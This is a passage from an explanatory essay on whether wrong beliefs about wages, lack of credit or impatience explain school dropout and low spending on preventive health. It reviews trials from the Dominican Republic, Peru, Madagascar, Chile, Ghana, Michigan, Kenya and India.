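Steeper discounting is another possible explanation. Even at the measured wages, secondary school pays only for a boy who discounts the future at less than about 9 percent a year. At 12 percent he would do better to leave, and hearing the true figures would not change his mind. *Time preferences and their life outcome correlates* reviews several studies that link impatience to less schooling. In one, Swedish children who were less patient at 13 later did worse at school and got less education, although an American dataset showed no link between patience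 and school performance. If the poorer Dominican boys were less patient than the others, the trial would have had the same result without any credit constraint.

Dean and Sautmann found in Mali that a shortage of cash can make people look impatient, so a survey of the boys' patience would not have shown whether they were impatient or short of cash. Trials that change what school costs poor families provide more direct evidence on credit.

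### How much did distant earnings matter?

The response of the less poor boys is evidence against the most extreme short-sightedness. The statement was about wages at ages 30 to 40, and a boy who gave no weight to wages that far off would have had little reason to act on it. Present bias is still possible, since a β below 1 shrinks future payoffs without removing them.

The response is weaker evidence of how patient the boys were because more than three quarters of the rise in the perceived gain from secondary school came from a lower expected wage without it. Relative to the uninformed boys, the informed boys lowered that expected wage by 284 pesos and raised their expected wage with secondary school by only 82 pesos. As Jensen points out, a lower wage for early leavers also reduces what a boy gives up by staying in school, and he would give up those earnings over the next few years.

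If the boys applied the lower figure to their teenage wages as well, the resulting drop in forgone pay accounted for about a sixth of the improvement in school's value at a 5 percent discount rate and almost half at 20 percent. Even a fairly impatient boy could have found the news relevant. Distant earnings probably mattered too, though the experiment cannot show how much, because giving up less pay would not keep a boy in school if he expected nothing from it later, unless he liked school for its own sake. The interviewers also asked only about wages at ages 30 to 40, and a boy who revised that figure may not have changed his mind about what he could earn at 15.

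### Statistics and role models in Madagascar

Average earnings may not persuade a child who thinks they do not apply to people like her. Nguyen (2008), in *Information, Role Models and Perceived Returns to Education*, tested role models as an alternative in Madagascar. Some schools presented statistics on what people with more education earn, and others brought in a role model who talked about personal experience. The children were in fourth grade, several years younger than the Dominican boys. *Changing Perceptions of Educational Returns in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Evans and Mendez Acosta, 2024), a review of thirteen trials, reports that around a third of the Malagasy pupils could not say what people with different levels of schooling earned. Children from homes with less educated adults were the most likely not to know.

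Hearing the statistics raised average test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The gain was 0.37 standard deviations among those who had underestimated the return. This difference is better evidence for the role of beliefs than Jensen's check on boys who barely revised their beliefs, because Nguyen grouped people by what they believed before they heard the statistics. Attendance rose by 3.5 percentage points, but this result was only marginally significant. Presenting and discussing the statistics cost about 8 cents per pupil.

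A role model from a poor background raised average scores by 0.17 standard deviations, mainly because poor children's scores rose by 0.27, while one from a rich background had no effect. Poor children may have seen the success of someone who started out like them as evidence about their own prospects, and the success of a rich person as irrelevant. Nguyen concluded that presenting statistics alone was generally the most effective approach.

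The poor children's gains in Madagascar are some evidence that the poorer Dominican boys left school for lack of money. Working harder at a school one already attends takes effort now for a reward many years away, but it does not require a loan. If poverty made people too impatient to care about distant wages, the poor Malagasy children should not have responded either. The comparison is loose, however, because the Malagasy children were younger, their parents may have made many of the decisions, and a role model can inspire a child for reasons unrelated to wages. Nguyen also measured results only over the first few months, too soon to learn whether the children who worked harder stayed in school longer.

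## Did later and larger information campaigns have the same effect?

Most later campaigns had smaller effects than Jensen's, and several had none. Evans and Mendez Acosta pooled their thirteen trials, converting the results to standard deviations to make different outcomes comparable. On average, information improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.08 standard deviations, school participation by 0.02 and learning by 0.05. If half of a group would otherwise have stayed in school, an increase of 0.02 means one more student in every hundred stays. An increase of 0.05 in learning moves a pupil from the 50th percentile of the class to the 52nd. The median education programme in a developing country has larger effects, about 0.07 on access to school and 0.10 on learning.

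The results varied widely. Researchers tested 23 versions of the campaigns, and only three raised participation by a statistically significant amount. One of the three, a set of leaflets in Georgia, led students to change their university subject but did not keep anyone in school longer. Evans and Mendez Acosta counted such choices as participation. Averaging these choices with enrolment can also hide a real effect. The Peruvian videos described below reduced dropout, but the result is no longer significant when combined with other measures.

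The average effect is also small because many students started out too optimistic about the return to education. In four of the twelve trials that recorded prior beliefs, students generally underestimated the return. In two they generally overestimated it, and in the other six the error depended on the level of schooling or the type of student. In one Colombian trial, four out of five students overestimated what college graduates earn. Accurate figures should make such students less keen on college. Across the trials, people who had been too optimistic corrected their beliefs about as readily as people who had been too pessimistic. An average effect near zero may therefore combine encouragement for some students with discouragement for others.

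### Soap operas in Dominican schools

The Dominican trial is the closest large-scale successor to Jensen's. James Berry and colleagues worked with the education ministry on four fifteen-minute soap-opera-style videos about eighth-graders deciding whether to stay in school. J-PAL LAC's *Learning the Value of Education in the Dominican Republic*, the trial's final report, says a lottery divided 599 public schools into three groups in 2015. At 200 schools, seventh- and eighth-graders watched a version with wage statistics. At 198, they watched a "persuasive" version, which said that education leads to higher pay but gave no figures. The other 201 schools showed no video. J-PAL's project page of the same name lists about 43,000 students. In 2016 the researchers expanded the trial to 2,469 schools and to all grades from seventh to twelfth.

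Three months after the first showing, the videos had no detectable effect on dropout. A year later, dropout was 2.8 percentage points lower among students whose schools had shown the statistical version in 2015, and 2.6 points lower for the persuasive version. Videos shown in 2016 again had no significant effect within a few months. The researchers concluded that the effect takes a year to appear. But the schools that showed the videos in 2015 showed them again in 2016, so a second viewing may partly explain the lower dropout.

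The success of the persuasive version makes it less clear that students were leaving school because of wrong beliefs about wages. If they were, the correct figures should have helped more than a general assurance that education pays. Students who saw the statistics two years running did gain more on national tests than those who saw the persuasive version twice (0.13 standard deviations against 0.08), but chance could easily explain the difference. Perhaps the assurance was enough to raise students' wage estimates. But both versions also covered scholarships and told stories about students who overcame obstacles, and the scholarship information or the stories could have kept students in school without changing their beliefs about wages.

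The effect probably shrank when the government made the videos compulsory nationwide in 2018. Agte and colleagues found that only 37 percent of schools that received the ministry's usual instructions sent proof that they had shown the videos, compared with 83 percent in the trial. If the effect on dropout fell in proportion, it would be a little over 1 percentage point instead of 3. Telling principals about the trial's good results did not make them more likely to show the videos, but two reminder calls raised the share of schools that did by 20 percentage points.

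### Videos, tablets and phone calls in Peru

Peru ran a similar campaign at about the same time. *Randomized control trial impact evaluations examining the effects of an information campaign* (Neilson, Gallego and Molina, 2018) reports on videos for schools and a more detailed tablet presentation that students and parents used individually. The video trial covered 2,611 urban schools and 249 rural ones, according to J-PAL's *Role of Information on the Returns of Post-Primary Education on School Dropout*.

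Delivery was again a problem. In the first year, only about a third of the urban schools chosen to show the videos did so. One-year dropout fell significantly only among fifth- and sixth-graders, by 0.2 percentage points. The researchers then sent the materials again and set up a call centre, and the share of schools showing the videos doubled. Over two years, urban dropout fell by 1.8 points, or nearly a fifth. Evans and Mendez Acosta report a fall of 7.2 points in rural areas, where research staff visited every school and showed the videos themselves.

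The tablet presentation led students and parents to expect higher wages and made them about 10 percent more likely to plan for more education. Neilson and colleagues measured these changes right after the presentation, so the results are good evidence that people understood the figures but weak evidence that anyone later acted on them.

The Peruvian students' beliefs also show why "underestimating the return" can be ambiguous. The median student expected university graduates to earn 31 percent less than they did. Yet students thought that a university graduate earned 2.9 times as much as a secondary graduate, when the true figure was about 2.2. Suppose the true monthly wages are 1,000 soles after secondary school and 2,200 after university. A student with both errors would expect about 520 and 1,520. She would underestimate the monthly gain from university by about 200 soles, and the monthly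 wage she gives up while studying by about 480. The correct figures would raise both the benefit and the cost she expects, so they might not change her decision.

During the pandemic, the Peruvian ministry broadcast the videos on public television. In *Lights, camera, school*, Gallego, Molina and Neilson (2025) studied phone calls that encouraged families to watch. The trial covered about 80,000 ninth- and tenth-graders at 1,978 urban schools with high dropout rates. The ministry tried to call families at half of the schools, and about 51 percent of those families received the message about the programme. The following year, the dropout rate was 10.2 percent at the schools not chosen for calls and about 0.6 percentage points lower at the schools that were.

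This result is fragile. In the simplest analysis, it is only marginally significant once the researchers allow for similarities among classmates. The lottery selected schools, but the researchers did not allow for similarities among students at the same school, so the uncertainty may be larger than reported.

It is also unclear what the calls changed. The two broadcasts drew about 0.15 percent of households in the cities with ratings data. Families who had been called may have watched more than others, but nobody recorded whether they did. Gallego and colleagues argue that the programme mattered rather than the call itself, because a general message about the value of education had no detectable effect on families who could not receive the channel. But those families were poorer than the rest, and which message a family heard was not randomly assigned.

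The calls had their largest effect at the poorest schools, where dropout fell by about 2.2 points, and almost none at the others. Jensen had found the opposite among families, with no response from the poorer boys. Across the trials that Evans and Mendez Acosta reviewed, neither poor nor less poor students showed a significant change in participation. Jensen's result is therefore not a general rule about information and poverty, though credit constraints may still explain it in his setting. Peruvian schools stayed mostly closed through 2021, so a teenager could probably stay enrolled without giving up as much paid work as a Dominican boy had to.

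### Why did Mexico and China differ?

In one of two smaller trials in the review, which had contrasting results, Avitabile and de Hoyos gave tenth-graders in Mexico information about earnings. The information did not change how many later took a national exam, but those who took it scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, more than four times the average gain in the review. Students who received the information also reported working harder. As in Madagascar, students could respond this way without a loan.

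Prior beliefs explain only part of the Mexican result. Students had underestimated earnings after high school by 11 percent, so the true figure gave them a reason to value finishing high school more. But boys had overestimated their earnings after university by 27 percent and girls by 37 percent, so the true figures gave them less reason to go to university. Most of the campaigns in the review also included other information, such as how to pay for college, which may have contributed.

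Loyalka and colleagues' trial in China did not significantly raise participation. The students already believed that more schooling leads to higher wages, but their estimates of a university graduate's pay ranged from 1,300 to 13,000 yuan a month. Telling them a single average would raise some students' expectations and lower others', so it could make everyone better informed without raising enrolment overall. Many students also overestimated the cost of vocational high school. The median guess was 5,000 yuan a year when the true cost was 3,000, and information about wages would not correct that mistake.

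### Did students hear the right number?

The campaigns in the Dominican Republic and Peru took their wage figures from household surveys, so the selection problem may have made schooling look more profitable than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying laws that raised the school-leaving age. People born just after the cut-off had to stay in school longer than people born just before it, but the two groups should otherwise be alike.

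In *The Returns to Education*, Clark and Nielsen (2026) collected 79 estimates of this kind from 53 papers. On average, the estimates put the gain in earnings from an extra year of school at 8.2 percent. They argue that the true figure is only 0 to 3 percent, and that the average is too high because studies that found little or no gain were less likely to be published.

Clark and Nielsen's first piece of evidence is that less precise studies reported larger returns. Each additional percentage point of standard error went with about 1.4 points of extra return. An imprecise estimate has to be large to be statistically significant, so if researchers and journals favour significant results, the imprecise studies they publish will tend to have large estimates. Without such a preference, precision and size should be unrelated. Extrapolating the trend to a perfectly precise study gives a return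 of about 3 percent.

Clark and Nielsen also noticed that almost a quarter of the estimates were between 0 and 4 percent, while very few were negative. If many true returns were that low, sampling error should have pushed more estimates below zero. They infer that researchers or journals had discarded negative results as implausible, which would make the true average lower still.

The size of the correction is in dispute. Clark and Nielsen also tried a standard method that gives a return of 6.1 to 6.4 percent, although they doubt its reliability. Crawfurd (2026), in a comment also called *The Returns to Education*, repeated their analysis with a wider set of methods, all of which gave a return of around 5 to 6 percent. He attributes Clark and Nielsen's near-zero figure to their assumption that researchers suppressed large numbers of negative results. When he applied their procedure to simulated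 data with a positive return, it underestimated that return. This is a good reason to prefer 5 to 6 percent, since a near-zero estimate from that procedure doesn't show that the real return is close to zero.

The difference matters a lot for the Dominican boys. The table applies each figure to four years of secondary school, with a 5 percent discount rate and the other assumptions unchanged. Under these assumptions, the wages a boy gives up are worth about 135,000 pesos.

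| Return per year of school | Wage gain after four years | Present value of the gain (pesos) | Gain minus wages given up (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (top of Clark and Nielsen's range) | 13% | 71,000 | −64,000 |
| 5.5% (middle of Crawfurd's range) | 24% | 135,000 | 0 |
| 8.2% (uncorrected average) | 37% | 210,000 | +75,000 |

If the return to schooling was 8.2 percent, boys who left were passing up a very good investment. If it was 5.5 percent, they lost nothing financially by leaving. If it was 3 percent, leaving was the right choice, and their belief that secondary school would raise wages by 9 percent, or about 2 percent a year, was closer to the truth than the interviewer's figure of 41 percent.

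These averages may not fit the Dominican Republic. Most of the 53 papers concern rich countries, and the average return was 11.3 percent in poor and middle-income countries against 6.6 percent in rich ones. Clark and Nielsen think publication bias explains this gap too, because the estimates from poorer countries are less precise and the gap disappears once they allow for that. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2026), in *Causal returns to education*, instead argue that an extra year of school is worth more where people have little schooling. The estimates are still useful here because school-leaving laws affect students who would otherwise have left, the same students that information campaigns are meant to keep in school.

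### Is it fair to tell students an average?

Even a correct average can mislead, because almost nobody's gain matches it. Suppose that secondary school raises wages by 48 percent for half of the boys and not at all for the rest. The average gain is 24 percent, so under the table's assumptions, a boy who hears only the average would expect to break even. But half of the boys would gain about 135,000 pesos by staying in school, and the other half would lose as much. If a boy has some idea which group he is in, because he struggles in class or knows that local employers ignore diplomas, his own low estimate may be more accurate for him than the official average.

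Campaigns can give students more information than an average wage. The Dominican videos showed the wages of 100 representative adults at each level of schooling and explained that luck and school performance affect earnings. A trial in India reported wages at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Both approaches show students how much wages vary, but not where their own wages will fall, and neither corrects for the selection problem.

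Accurate information can also lead people to invest less. This helps students who are about to borrow for a degree that pays badly. In Chile, low-achieving students from poor families who applied to low-earning degree programmes overestimated what past graduates earned by more than 100 percent. Evans and Mendez Acosta worry more about young children, whose future earnings are very uncertain and whose parents make the decision. Parents who learn that schooling pays more for boys might move money from a daughter to a son. In Malawi, parents who received accurate reports on their children's school performance similarly shifted resources towards the stronger pupils. Evans and Mendez Acosta conclude that outsiders should very carefully examine any campaign that could have this effect.

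Withholding the figures is also hard to defend, because families then decide with worse information. But people running a campaign to reduce dropout have a reason to present the most encouraging number, and the student bears the loss if that number is wrong. They should at least tell her that the figure compares different people and that her own gain may be smaller.

### Good value, but a small part of the problem

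A campaign can have a tiny effect and still be worth paying for. Once the Peruvian school videos had been made, showing them cost less than 5 cents per student. The phone calls cost about $1.50 per student. If they reduced dropout by 0.6 percentage points, the ministry spent about $250 for each additional student who stayed enrolled. The calls were good value if the benefit to that student, minus what she gave up by staying, was more than $250.

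Neither the calls nor the school videos prevented most dropout. Of every 1,000 students in the group chosen for calls, about six stayed because of them and about 96 left anyway. The two-year effect of the videos was larger, but around four fifths of the urban students who would have dropped out without them still did.

Wrong beliefs may cause more or less dropout than the reductions of 6 percent in one case and a fifth in the other imply. Half of the families in the phone trial never received the message, and many schools never showed the videos, so a campaign that fully corrected everyone's beliefs might do more. But the Dominican results suggest that some of the effect may have come from encouragement or news about scholarships, in which case wrong beliefs about wages explain less. Dropping out may also have been the right choice for some of the students who left.

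Others may have believed the figures and still been unable to act on them. Neilson and colleagues found some support for this in families that received Juntos, a Peruvian cash transfer for poor households. The information campaign significantly reduced child labour in these families, while the reduction in other families was smaller and not significant. Information may have worked better when families also received money, although Juntos was not randomly assigned. In the later phone trial, the effect on dropout did not differ significantly between families with and without the transfer.

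## Does lack of money or credit keep people out of school?

In the United States and Latin America, teenagers from rich families are much more likely to go to college than teenagers from poor ones. Rich children also tend to be better prepared, so this gap doesn't by itself show that poor families lack money or credit. Suppose 80 percent of students with good grades enrol and 10 percent of those with bad grades, whatever their families earn. If 70 percent of rich teenagers and 30 percent of poor ones have good grades, then 59 percent of the rich and 31 percent of the poor will enrol, even though nobody is short of money. Rich teenagers may also expect to gain more from college, or have parents who would pay for it even if it didn't raise their children's earnings. The income split in Jensen's Dominican trial has the same weakness, since the poorer boys may have differed in more than money.

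A better test changes only what a family can pay. A loan at a market interest rate does this, because it lets a student spend future income now without making college cheaper. A grant or scholarship also lowers the price, so it will attract both students who could not pay and students who could have paid but thought college not quite worth the cost. Student loans are often subsidized too, so even they may not isolate the effect of credit.

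### Money or preparation in the United States

Carneiro and Heckman (2002), in *The Evidence on Credit Constraints in Post-secondary Schooling*, distinguished a shortage of money at college age from the long-run family factors that shape a child's abilities. They essentially compared young people with similar test scores and family backgrounds, and treated the remaining schooling gap between income groups as the most that a shortage of money could explain. They concluded that long-run factors explain most of the relationship between family income and schooling, and that at most 8 percent of the US population was short of credit for college.

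They also questioned a popular argument that credit constraints matter. Some studies estimate the return to schooling from people who went to college because it was cheap or close to home, and these estimates are often higher than those from simple comparisons of earnings. That could mean that lack of credit had been keeping out students with a lot to gain. But it could also mean that wages are higher in towns with colleges, in which case the method overstates the return.

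Carneiro and Heckman's data came from people who reached college age around 1980. Among Americans who reached it around 2000, family income had a much stronger effect on college attendance, even for students with similar test scores. Lochner and Monge-Naranjo (2011) reviewed the later evidence in *Credit Constraints in Education* and concluded that credit constraints had recently become important. Their earlier model, in *The Nature of Credit Constraints and Human Capital* (2010), suggests that this happened because college became more expensive and more profitable, so more students wanted to borrow above the government's limit for each student. The model accounts for the growing share of undergraduates who borrow the maximum and for the rise in private student loans.

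The later evidence is still indirect, because the effect of family income grew most among the least able students, and rich parents may pay for a weak student to attend college even when it will add little to the student's earnings.

Lochner and Monge-Naranjo also stress investment in early childhood, which complicates the argument about long-run factors. Parents who are short of money when their daughter is five may spend less on her development, and this will show up thirteen years later as low ability. A credit constraint would then have reduced her schooling, but a college loan would come too late to help.

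### Asking students whether they would borrow

Another approach is to ask students directly, as Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2007) did at Berea College in Kentucky for *The Effect of Credit Constraints on the College Drop-Out Decision*. Berea admits mainly students from poor families and charges no tuition, yet about half of its students leave without a degree, so the price of college cannot be the only reason they drop out.

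Free tuition does not provide spending money, and half the students expected to spend less than $600 that year on everything outside college costs. Early in 2002, the researchers asked 307 first-year students whether they would accept a loan to increase their spending, at a "fair" interest rate and with no repayment until they left Berea. Only 62 said yes, and half of those wanted $500 or less. Most of the others said they were happy with what they were spending and did not want less later.

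By the start of the next academic year, 17 of the 62 students who wanted a loan had dropped out (27 percent), compared with 35 of the other 245 (14 percent). Even if lack of credit caused all 17 departures, the other 35, or 67 percent of the total, must have had other causes. If we assume, more realistically, that without the constraint the 62 would have dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, lack of credit explains about 8 of the 52 departures. Adjusting for differences in ability, expected earnings and tastes barely changed this result, and Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner attribute 84 to 87 percent of dropout to causes other than credit. Among the 62 students who wanted a loan, however, lack of credit explained 40 to 48 percent of dropout.

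The survey probably overstates how many students were constrained, because accepting an imaginary loan is easy and impatient students would want one even if they weren't constrained. This makes the 67 percent figure more convincing. But everyone in the sample had already enrolled at a college that charged them nothing, so the results are weak evidence about students who face tuition or who never applied because their families needed their wages.

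### What happened when Chilean students could borrow?

Chile offers much more direct evidence on tuition, which averaged about $3,600 a year there in 2009, or 40 percent of the median family's income. The government gave students from the poorest four fifths of families access to tuition loans if they scored at least 475 on the national admission test, where the average score was 500. *Credit Access and College Enrollment* (Solis, 2013) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students who scored just above 475 with those who scored just below. A difference of a few points on a multiple-choice test is largely luck, so the two groups should be alike except that only the higher-scoring group could borrow.

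Just below the cut-off score of 475, 18.3 percent of students enrolled in college immediately, compared with 35.7 percent just above it. Enrolment did not jump at 475 among students who could not get the loans, either because their families were too rich or because they had not filled in the forms, so it is unlikely that the score itself encouraged students or impressed universities. Solis counted only students taking the test for the first time, since otherwise the most determined might have retaken it until they passed 475.

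| Family income | Enrolment just below 475 | Enrolment just above 475 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 15% | 35% |
| Richest fifth (not eligible for the loans) | 30% | 33% |

At this score, access to loans eliminated the income gap in enrolment. If poor students had been staying away because they were less well prepared or cared less about college, loans would not have made them as likely to enrol as rich students.

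Some students who missed the cut-off enrolled later. Access to loans nearly doubled immediate enrolment, but it raised the share who enrolled at any time in the years Solis observed by 15 percentage points, or about half. The extra students did not quickly leave, as access to loans raised enrolment in the second year from about 10 to 30 percent, and in the third from about 5 to 24 percent.

The main objection is that the loans were generous. One of the two programmes charged interest of about 2 percent above inflation, limited repayments to 5 percent of the borrower's income, and cancelled any remaining debt after 15 years. About half of its borrowers defaulted. The other charged 6 percent above inflation, but the World Bank put its default rate at 36 percent. A student who doesn't expect to repay a loan will treat it as a grant, so enrolment may have risen partly because college had become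 cheaper.

Solis tested whether price alone affected enrolment, using a scholarship for students from the poorest two fifths of families who scored at least 550. These students could already borrow, so the scholarship changed only the price. It cut tuition by about 90 percent for the 38 percent of students just above 550 who received it, yet enrolment did not rise at all. Evidently price was keeping few students at that level from enrolling. Students at 475 had much lower scores, though, and might have cared more about the price.

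Solis's other evidence is enrolment at private universities among students close to 475. Only the more expensive of the two state-backed loan programmes was available there. Over the three years he studied, enrolment roughly doubled among students from the poorest fifth of families but did not change significantly among those from the second-richest fifth. The second-richest fifth could generally get ordinary bank loans already, so they should have responded too if the state-backed loans had attracted students mainly by being cheap. This is good evidence that access to money mattered more than a subsidy, though some families with enough income for a bank loan would have failed the bank's other conditions. It does not rule out present bias, because a loan also moves the cost of college into the future.

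The loans also seem to have kept students in college. According to Solis's summary on Development Impact, a World Bank blog, they reduced dropout by 6 percentage points after the first year and 11 points after the second. Comparing dropout among enrolled students can mislead, though, because the loans changed who enrolled. *Measuring the Effect of Student Loans on College Persistence* avoids this problem by studying Chileans who were already at university and retook the admission test after their first year. Those who became eligible for loans were more likely to return. Tuition probably explains the contrast with Berea. A Chilean student without a loan had to find thousands of dollars a year, whereas half of the Berea students who wanted a loan asked for $500 or less.

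### Can expected returns reveal a credit constraint?

A survey of expected earnings can help when there is no loan programme to study. In *Understanding the income gradient in college attendance in Mexico*, Kaufmann (2014) used young Mexicans' estimates of their future earnings to ask whether the poor stayed out of college because they expected low returns or because something stopped them despite high expected returns.

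Suppose college costs $1,000 and raises earnings by a fixed amount every year. A rich student enrols if she expects at least $60 a year, a return of 6 percent, while a poor student enrols only if she expects at least $120. If both expect $100, only the rich student enrols, so the difference cannot come from their beliefs about earnings. Either the poor student has to pay more to borrow, perhaps because the only lender charges 12 percent, or she is less willing to wait for the earnings.

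Kaufmann found that poor students with high expected returns were particularly sensitive to the direct costs of college. Someone who expects a large profit should not change her mind over a small increase in cost unless she has trouble getting the money. Kaufmann's simulations suggest that lower costs would bring many poor students into college, and that these students expected returns at least as high as those of students already attending. An earlier version of *Understanding the Income Gradient in College Attendance in Mexico* also found that lower expected returns or higher perceived risk were not enough to explain why so few poor students enrolled.

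These results are better evidence against low expectations than against impatience. A very impatient student might also hesitate over an investment with a high return, so a small increase in cost could deter her. But impatience, like present bias, can keep her out of a profitable course only if her borrowing is limited.

Varying when fees are due could help separate a shortage of cash from impatience. Suppose a family must decide in September whether to enrol a child, and a lottery determines whether the fee is due in January or April. The family's harvest comes in March. For a family that discounts the future at 12 percent a year, three months' delay reduces the burden of the fee by less than 3 percent. Present bias should also matter little, since both dates are in the future when the family decides. But for a family with no cash before the harvest and no way to borrow, the later date could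 make enrolment possible. If enrolment is much higher with the April date, the likely reason is a shortage of cash.

### Free secondary school in Ghana

Students in Ghana expected very large returns from secondary school and still did not enrol. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2024), in *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories*, followed 2,064 rural teenagers who had won places at senior high schools in 2008 but had not taken them up. When interviewers asked why, 95 percent of those eligible for the study named money as the main reason. A year's fees were about 20 percent of Ghana's average income per person. The researchers gave 682 of the teenagers, chosen by lottery, a scholarship that paid all their fees for four years.

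According to J-PAL's *Multigenerational Benefits to Secondary Schooling in Ghana*, 75 percent of the winners enrolled in 2009, compared with 19 percent of the others. The gap narrowed as more of the others found the money, sometimes with help from aunts, uncles and other relatives, but remained large.

| Completed senior high school | No scholarship | Scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.7% | 77.9% |
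| Women | 39.8% | 67.2% |

Low expectations cannot explain why so many stayed out. On average, the teenagers believed finishing secondary school would raise their earnings by 276 percent. Someone who believed this would expect to recover four years of lost wages within about a year and a half of starting work, which would look like an excellent investment even with a β of 0.7.

The students were far too optimistic about getting government jobs. About 70 percent expected to have one by age 25 if they finished school, but only 6 percent of graduates had one by 26. Telling these students the truth about earnings might well have reduced enrolment.

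The trial does not isolate the effect of credit, because a scholarship is a grant rather than a loan. For students who went to school only because of the scholarship, it covered 2,328 cedis in fees, nearly two thirds of the total cost. The rest, about 1,294 cedis, was lost earnings and extra spending on school materials. A reduction that large might have attracted some students even if they could have borrowed. Duflo and colleagues interpret the result as the effect of easing a financial constraint. The teenagers' high expectations support this, since students who expected to gain so much should have been willing to borrow for the fees if anyone would lend to them.

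Duflo and colleagues describe a model, fitted by Fujimoto and colleagues partly to the results of the same trial, that challenges this interpretation. In the model, few Ghanaian households are credit-constrained, and most students who stay out of school do so by choice. Duflo and colleagues point out that it predicts an effect on completion about a quarter smaller than the one they measured. It also predicts that making secondary school free nationwide would raise enrolment by 10 percent, but enrolment rose by more than 20 percent after Ghana did so in 2017. These errors count against the model, but they do not show how much of the response came from lower prices.

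Later outcomes make it unclear whether the teenagers who stayed out of school had been underinvesting. By 2023, when they were about 32, the scholarship had not detectably raised men's earnings. It had raised women's earnings by about 30 percent, partly because twice as many of them had government jobs. Many graduates had spent years trying to get into the training programmes that lead to such jobs, and the government froze most hiring outside health and education from 2015 to 2019. Men may still benefit later, but so far a family that kept a son out of school seems to have given up little income, even if it did so for lack of money.

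Daughters lost more than sons when their families couldn't pay for school. Women who went to secondary school only because of the scholarship went on to college or other advanced training almost as often as women who would have gone to secondary school anyway, but men in the same position rarely did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a family able to pay for only one child may choose a son over a more talented daughter because women are less likely to stay in paid work. The benefits also went beyond earnings. J-PAL reports that 2.2 percent of the children of women who won scholarships died before age three, compared with 4 percent of the children of women who didn't.

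Scholarships are an expensive way to relieve credit constraints, because many go to families who would have found the money anyway. In Ghana, about 73 of every 100 scholarship winners finished school, but 45 would have finished without the scholarship. At roughly $480 for each winner who finished, that is about $1,250 for each additional graduate. A loan that families repaid would cost much less, but lenders might struggle to collect from graduates who spend years looking for work.

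### A promise of aid that students could already get

A scholarship can also change behaviour without giving most students any new money. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) tested an offer called HAIL, which promised high-achieving students from poor families four years of free tuition at the University of Michigan if they were admitted. Most would have qualified for the same grants without the offer, but would have found out only after applying. J-PAL notes that the offer came before application deadlines and required no paperwork after admission.

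A lottery decided who received the offer, which raised enrolment at the university's campuses by 21 percentage points. A shortage of money cannot easily explain this increase, since the grants were already available. Students may not have known about the aid, doubted that they would get it, or given up on a complicated application with an uncertain reward. The grants alone may therefore have had little effect on where they applied.

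The HAIL offer did give some students from homeowning families more aid than they would otherwise have received. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the university's usual free-tuition programme excluded families with more than $50,000 in assets, and rising house prices had put over a third of low-income Michigan families above that limit.

The certainty of free tuition probably mattered more than being spared the forms. The Hechinger Report says nearly all students who received the promise filled in the federal aid forms anyway, and earlier than other students did. A second experiment compared different kinds of promise. Unconditional promises made before admission worked best, according to the Ford School's *Michelmore and research team find unconditional, pre-admission free tuition policies* (2022).

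HAIL mainly changed where students went to college, not whether they went. Most of the students it attracted would otherwise have attended a less selective four-year college. Six years later, the offer had not raised the share with a bachelor's degree, but it had raised the share with a degree from a highly selective college by 12 percentage points. These students also had unusually good grades and lived in a country with extensive financial aid, while the Ghanaian teenagers had no comparable grant available. But the Ghanaian scholarship guaranteed four years of fees in advance, and some families may have responded to that guarantee as well as the money.

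## What raises spending on preventive health: credit, cash or information?

Insecticide-treated bed nets protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, yet many families who live with the disease will not buy one even at a heavy discount. Lack of credit can easily explain why a teenager who cannot find several hundred dollars for fees stays out of school, but it is a less obvious reason for a family to turn down a net that costs 60 cents.

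### How fast does demand fall as the price rises?

In a 2007 trial in Kenya, prenatal clinics offered women bed nets worth $7 at one of four prices, and a lottery set each clinic's price. Dupas and Miguel report how many women took a net.

| Price of the net | Women who took it |
|---|---|
| Free | 99% |
| 15 cents | 92% |
| 30 cents | 72% |
| 60 cents | 39% |

Only twenty clinics took part, but demand also fell steeply among other Kenyan households as the price rose. When these households received discount vouchers valid for three months, 73 percent bought a net at 60 cents, 33 percent at $1.50 and 6 percent at $3.50.

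Dupas and Miguel compared 15 combinations of country and product, including soap, vitamins, water filters and latrine slabs. Demand collapsed as soon as the product stopped being free in only two of them, deworming pills and chlorine for drinking water, both in Kenya. They think reviewers, who often describe such a collapse as the general pattern, have misread the evidence. Most families would pay something, though few would pay the market price. At 50 cents, more than 65 percent of households bought the product in nine of the 13 cases that included that price.

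At the Kenyan clinics, about 60 percent of the women who took a net were using it two months later, whatever price they had faced. This suggests that families don't usually refuse a net because they have little use for one. If they did, women who took a net only because it was cheap should have used it less than women who paid more. The researchers also gave some buyers a surprise refund to test whether having paid makes people feel obliged to use a product, and the refund made no difference to use.

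In Zambia, by contrast, households that had agreed to pay a higher price for a bottle of chlorine were more likely to have used it within six weeks. High prices therefore seem to have deterred many women who would have used a net, while some of the people they deterred from buying chlorine had little interest in treating their water.

A lower price helps whatever the obstacle is, so a large drop in demand when prices rise does not show why people refuse to buy. Researchers have therefore held the price fixed and changed when people pay, how much cash they have, or what they know.

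### What happens when people can pay later?

Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues (2014), in *Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria*, worked with a small-loan provider in 141 villages in Orissa, India. In a third of the villages, the lender's clients could buy nets on credit at full price and repay within a year at 20 percent interest. Clients in another third received free nets, and those in the rest received neither nets nor loans to buy them. A net cost between 173 and 259 rupees, or three to five days' pay for a farm labourer.

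When households could buy nets on credit or for cash, 52 percent bought at least one, and only ten of the 309 buyers paid cash. Before the trial, more than half of the households said it would be difficult or impossible to borrow 500 rupees, roughly the price of two nets. Poorer households were also somewhat more likely to buy, which suggests that the loan made a difference.

In a later sale for cash only, about 11 percent of households bought a net, according to Dupas and Miguel. The gap between 11 and 52 percent is so large that credit very probably explains much of it. But the cash sale was a separate study at another time, so its households may have differed in other ways. Some borrowers also failed to repay in full, and anyone who expected not to repay would have been more willing to buy on credit, since they expected to pay less than the stated price.

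Offering loans raised the use of nets much less than giving them away. In the villages with free nets, 96 percent of households received at least one. Compared with villages that got no offer, the share of people who had slept under a treated net the night before rose by 46 percentage points with free nets and by 13 points with loans. Nearly half of the households offered loans declined, even though they could have taken a net home without paying anything that day, so lack of ready cash cannot have been the only obstacle.

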